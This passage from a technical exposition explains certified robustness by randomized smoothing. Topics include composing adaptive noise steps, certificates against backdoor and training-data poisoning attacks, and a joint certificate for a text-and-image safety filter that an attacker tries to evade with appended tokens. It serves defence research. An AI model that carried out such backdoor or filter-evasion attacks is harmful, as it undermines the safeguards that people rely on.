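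The half-space argument of Cohen and colleagues applies when an attack shifts a single Gaussian distribution by a fixed distance in a fixed direction. Here, how far and in what direction m₂ moves depends on m₁. The pairs (m₁, m₂) with the lowest likelihood ratios therefore generally form a curved region, whose shape may depend on a large neural network. One could apply the half-space bound to each step in turn, but then the shifts r/σ₁ and r/σ₂ add up. For σ₁ = σ₂ = 1 and p_A = 0.99, this certifies a radius of only 1.163, half the one-step radius.

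The post-processing rule gives a better bound. Suppose a statistician knows the clean image and the perturbation, and has to guess whether the classifier received the clean or the perturbed image. The statistician sees only two independent normal variables, t₁ and t₂, each with standard deviation 1. Their means are both 0 if the image is clean, and r/σ₁ and r/σ₂ if it is perturbed.

The statistician can produce m₁ from t₁, because the attack affects m₁ only along the direction of v, and the noise in all other directions is easy to generate. Once m₁ is known, the statistician also knows the direction and distance the attack would move m₂, and can produce m₂ from t₂. If the distance is less than r, the statistician shrinks t₂ and adds fresh noise to bring the standard deviation back to 1. The pair (m₁, m₂) is therefore a processed version of (t₁, t₂) and contains no more information about the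 attack than (t₁, t₂) does.

The attack moves the point (t₁, t₂) by a fixed distance in the plane, r · √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²). The half-space argument does apply to this movement, so the two steps act like a single step with noise σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

With σ₁ = σ₂ = 1, the combined σ is 0.707, and the certified radius for p_A = 0.99 falls from 2.326 to 1.645. A classifier that averaged two independent noisy copies of the image would also have noise of 0.707 and get the same radius. The decrease is therefore not a flaw in the proof, and letting the second step depend on the first does not reduce the radius further. To keep the radius at 2.326, each step needs noise of √2.

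Rényi divergences add in the same way. The likelihood ratio of the pair is the product of the two steps' ratios, so the bounds on their moments multiply and the divergences sum to at most αr²/(2σ²), with the same combined σ. The certificate loses tightness only at the end, when it compares this total with the divergence needed to change the votes, because a label preserves only part of the divergence between its inputs. In the example, the Rényi radius is 1.349, or 82 percent of 1.645, the same share as for one step.

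### A classifier that looks twice

Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, used this rule to build a new defence. One of them is Mathias Lecuyer, the first author of the PixelDP paper. For one Gaussian step, their proof from f-differential privacy gives the familiar tight radius. For k Gaussian steps, each of which may depend on all earlier outputs, they prove a certified radius of

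R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2 · √(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k²)).

The defence is for attacks that may change every pixel value by up to a limit c. Such an attack can move an image with d values by a Euclidean distance of c · √d, so ordinary smoothing must divide its certified radius by √d. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is 388. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the certificate covers changes of up to 0.003 per value, less than one brightness step.

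In the first step, a network takes a noisy copy of the image and produces a mask, which gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. The second step multiplies the clean image by the mask and adds noise. The attacker can move the masked image by at most c · ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The second step can therefore use only ‖w‖/√d times as much noise without weakening the guarantee. The attacker can also influence the mask through the first noisy copy, but the composition theorem accounts for this.

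Suppose the combined noise level is σ = 0.5. Lyu and colleagues split it equally between two steps, so each starts with noise of 0.71. If the mask keeps a quarter of the image at full weight and blanks out the rest, the second step's noise drops to 0.35. A weighted average of the two noisy images then has noise of 0.32 on the remaining pixels, compared with 0.5 in ordinary smoothing.

The mask doesn't help against Euclidean attacks, because an attacker can put the whole perturbation on pixels with weight 1. The masked image then moves as far as the original does.

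The two-step defence gained most when images had a lot of irrelevant background. On CIFAR-10 images pasted onto 96-by-96-pixel backgrounds, with σ = 1, it reached 56.3 percent ordinary accuracy, compared with 41.3 percent for the best alternative. Without added backgrounds, the difference was 1.3 points at σ = 1, and at lower noise a fixed mask did slightly better than the adaptive one. These tests used only 200 images.

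The other two datasets were CelebA, where the task was to tell whether a person's mouth is slightly open, and ImageNet. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | σ | Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary smoothing | Two-step defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.25 | 0.002 | 68.3 | 84.7 |
| CelebA | 0.5 | 0.004 | 45.0 | 79.3 |
| CelebA | 1.0 | 0.008 | 21.3 | 49.3 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.001 | 48.9 | 50.5 |
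| ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.005 | 21.7 | 23.1 |

The mouth takes up a small part of a face picture, so the mask can remove most of the image. ImageNet objects often fill the frame, which probably explains why the gains there are small. The gain of 1.6 points is also for changes of a quarter of a brightness step, which an ordinary image file can't store. On CIFAR-10, certifying one image took 26 seconds instead of 12.

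*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the idea to many steps. A diffusion model starts from pure noise, and the input image guides it at each denoising step. The method treats each guiding step as a Gaussian release of information about the image. It uses privacy filters, which let the noise in later steps depend on earlier results as long as the total privacy loss stays below a preset limit.

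### Poisoned training data

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained network responds to a trigger in a test image. A certificate against such attacks must cover changes to both the training data and the test image. Smoothing still works if one also randomizes the training. One trains many networks, each with fresh randomness, and uses each to label a noisy copy of the test image. p_A is then the probability that a training run and a noisy copy produce the winning class.

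In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who adds or removes up to R training examples and perturbs the test image by a limited Euclidean distance. They train with DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for differentially private training. Each step picks a small random batch, limits the length of each example's gradient, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. The certificate composes thousands of these steps with the noise added to the test image.

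Because a poisoned example is only sometimes in the batch, the attack shifts each training step by a random amount. The certificate then depends on comparing mixtures of Gaussians, for which the simple Gaussian rule is no longer exact. But the log-likelihood ratios still add across steps, so the distribution of their total is the convolution of the distributions for each step. Existing privacy software computes this convolution numerically, rounding so that errors can only weaken the guarantee.

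The result is a privacy profile δ(ε) for the whole procedure. Saxena and colleagues insert it into PixelDP's inequality, choosing the best ε for each class and allowing negative values, which also covers the bound on the other classes. The prediction is safe if

max over ε of e^(−ε) · (p_A − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − p_B − δ(ε)) > 1.

The first term is the winner's smallest possible share, and the second is 1 minus the runner-up's largest possible share. Each split of R into additions and removals has its own profile, because a single profile for all splits would give a weaker certificate.

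In their CIFAR-10 settings, each training step includes an image with probability 0.00256 and adds noise three times as large as the longest permitted gradient. They observe that such a step behaves almost like a Gaussian step with noise 3/0.00256, or about 1,170, when attack size is measured by the number of changed examples. Eight passes through the data take about 3,100 steps, which by the Gaussian rule act together like one step with noise of about 21. A prediction with p_A = 0.99 then withstands about 48 added or removed images out of 50,000. If the attacker can also move the test image by one standard deviation of its noise, the limit falls to about 44.

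Saxena and colleagues report higher certified accuracy against poisoning than an earlier analysis of DP-SGD based on Rényi divergence. That analysis left out how sensitivity grows with the number of poisoned examples, so they also compare their method with a corrected version. The accounting covers classifiers that use the network from every training step, but the vote uses only the final network, so the true robustness may be greater.

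The same framework covers Deep Partition Aggregation, an older defence that splits the training data into N parts and trains one network on each. Picking one of these networks at random is a noisy step with δ = R/N, because R changed examples can affect at most R networks. If δ_b(ε) is the profile of the noise on the test image, the combined profile is

δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(ε).

For N = 100, R = 10 and p_A = 0.99, the radius for the test image falls only from 2.33σ to 2.15σ.

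Rose and Oprea's framework describes the attacker in more detail. It sets separate limits on how many training examples the attacker can alter, how far each training image can move and how far the test image can move, and it specifies whether labels can change. The attacker can't add or remove examples. The defence trains each network on a random sample of the data (bagging) and adds noise to the sampled images, the test image and, optionally, the labels.

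A direct Neyman–Pearson solution is impractical here. With n examples and samples of size k, the noisy training set is a mixture of n^k distributions, and any change to the noise or the threat would require a new derivation. Rose and Oprea instead bound hockey-stick or Rényi divergences and solve the convex problem of Dvijotham and colleagues. They group the samples by j, the number of poisoned examples in each, bound the divergence within each group, and average the bounds, weighted by the probability of each j.

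Suppose an attacker has altered 100 of 10,000 training images, and each network trains on a random sample of 100 from the full set. The attacker can move each altered image and the test image by half a standard deviation of the noise. By the Gaussian rule, a sample with j altered images then shifts by ½ · √(j + 1) standard deviations. Averaged over j, the total variation distance is at most 0.27, so a class with 90 percent of the votes keeps at least 63 percent. Without sampling, each network trains on all 100 altered images, so the shift is 5.0 and the distance is 0.99, which is too large to certify the prediction.

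This explains their advantage over RAB, a defence that adds Gaussian noise to the entire training set. In a backdoor test on the handwritten digits 1 and 7, RAB's certified accuracy became trivial after 0.5 percent of the training data was poisoned. The new method still had a certified accuracy of over 45 percent when 2 percent was poisoned.

Adding noise to the images helps only if the attacker's changes are small. On the full MNIST dataset, when the attacker could move each altered image by a distance of 2, the certificate was hardly better than with bagging alone. Label noise helped only in tasks with two classes. The averaging step can also make the bound loose, because it computes the bound as if the classifier were given the list of drawn examples. Both poisoning defences also take a lot of computation. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 networks for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

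### Solving the Neyman–Pearson problem directly

A defence that combines several kinds of noise doesn't always need privacy accounting. Delattre and colleagues solved the Neyman–Pearson problem directly for a safety filter that reads a text and an image together. The attacker appends a few tokens (words or parts of words) to the text and perturbs the image. The defence replaces some of the tokens with random ones and adds Gaussian noise to the image.

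Separate certificates for text and image can't simply be combined, because the worst classifier considers both. It looks at the product of the two likelihood ratios, so the evidence it needs from the image depends on the text. If γ(z) is the likelihood ratio of a noisy text z and s the size of the image attack in units of noise, the worst classifier keeps the original label when the image's position along v is below

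s/2 + (log k − log γ(z))/s.

The threshold k is the only unknown. One adjusts k until the classifier's vote share on the clean input is p_A, then calculates its vote share under attack.

Suppose the noisy text has two possible values, a and b, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 for the clean text and 0.4 and 0.6 for the attacked text. With p_A = 0.99 and s = 1, the worst classifier's boundary lies at 3.45 for a and at 1.66 for b. Under attack, the original label still gets 84 percent of the votes. Privacy accounting would give the same answer, since summing over the possible texts is an exact form of the convolution that Saxena and colleagues compute numerically.

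For real texts, the sum would be enormous, and the certificate must cover every possible attack on the text. Delattre and colleagues avoid this problem with noise that treats all tokens alike, so only the number of appended tokens matters. On 100 examples, their joint certificate covered an average image radius of 3.76 with one appended token, compared with 3.99 for an image-only certificate. It covered an average of 3.07 tokens, compared with 3.26 for a text-only certificate.

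These large radii depend on a very lenient threshold. The filter flags an input if the probability of "unsafe" exceeds 0.000046, which adds 3.91σ to the radius a majority vote would give. The calculation takes less than a second per example, while running the model on the noisy copies takes about 500 seconds.

The direct route is better when there are only a few independent sources of noise and their likelihood ratios have a simple form. It needs no general theory of composition and gives the best possible bound for the given p_A. If later steps depend on earlier ones and all the noise is Gaussian, the Gaussian rule is just as easy to use and is as tight as any general guarantee can be. Numerical privacy profiles are better for training runs with thousands of randomly sampled steps, where software and worst-case analyses for each step already exist. Rényi accounting is useful when only the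 Rényi divergences have convenient formulas, but with Gaussian noise and two classes it certifies a radius nearly a fifth smaller than the tight one.
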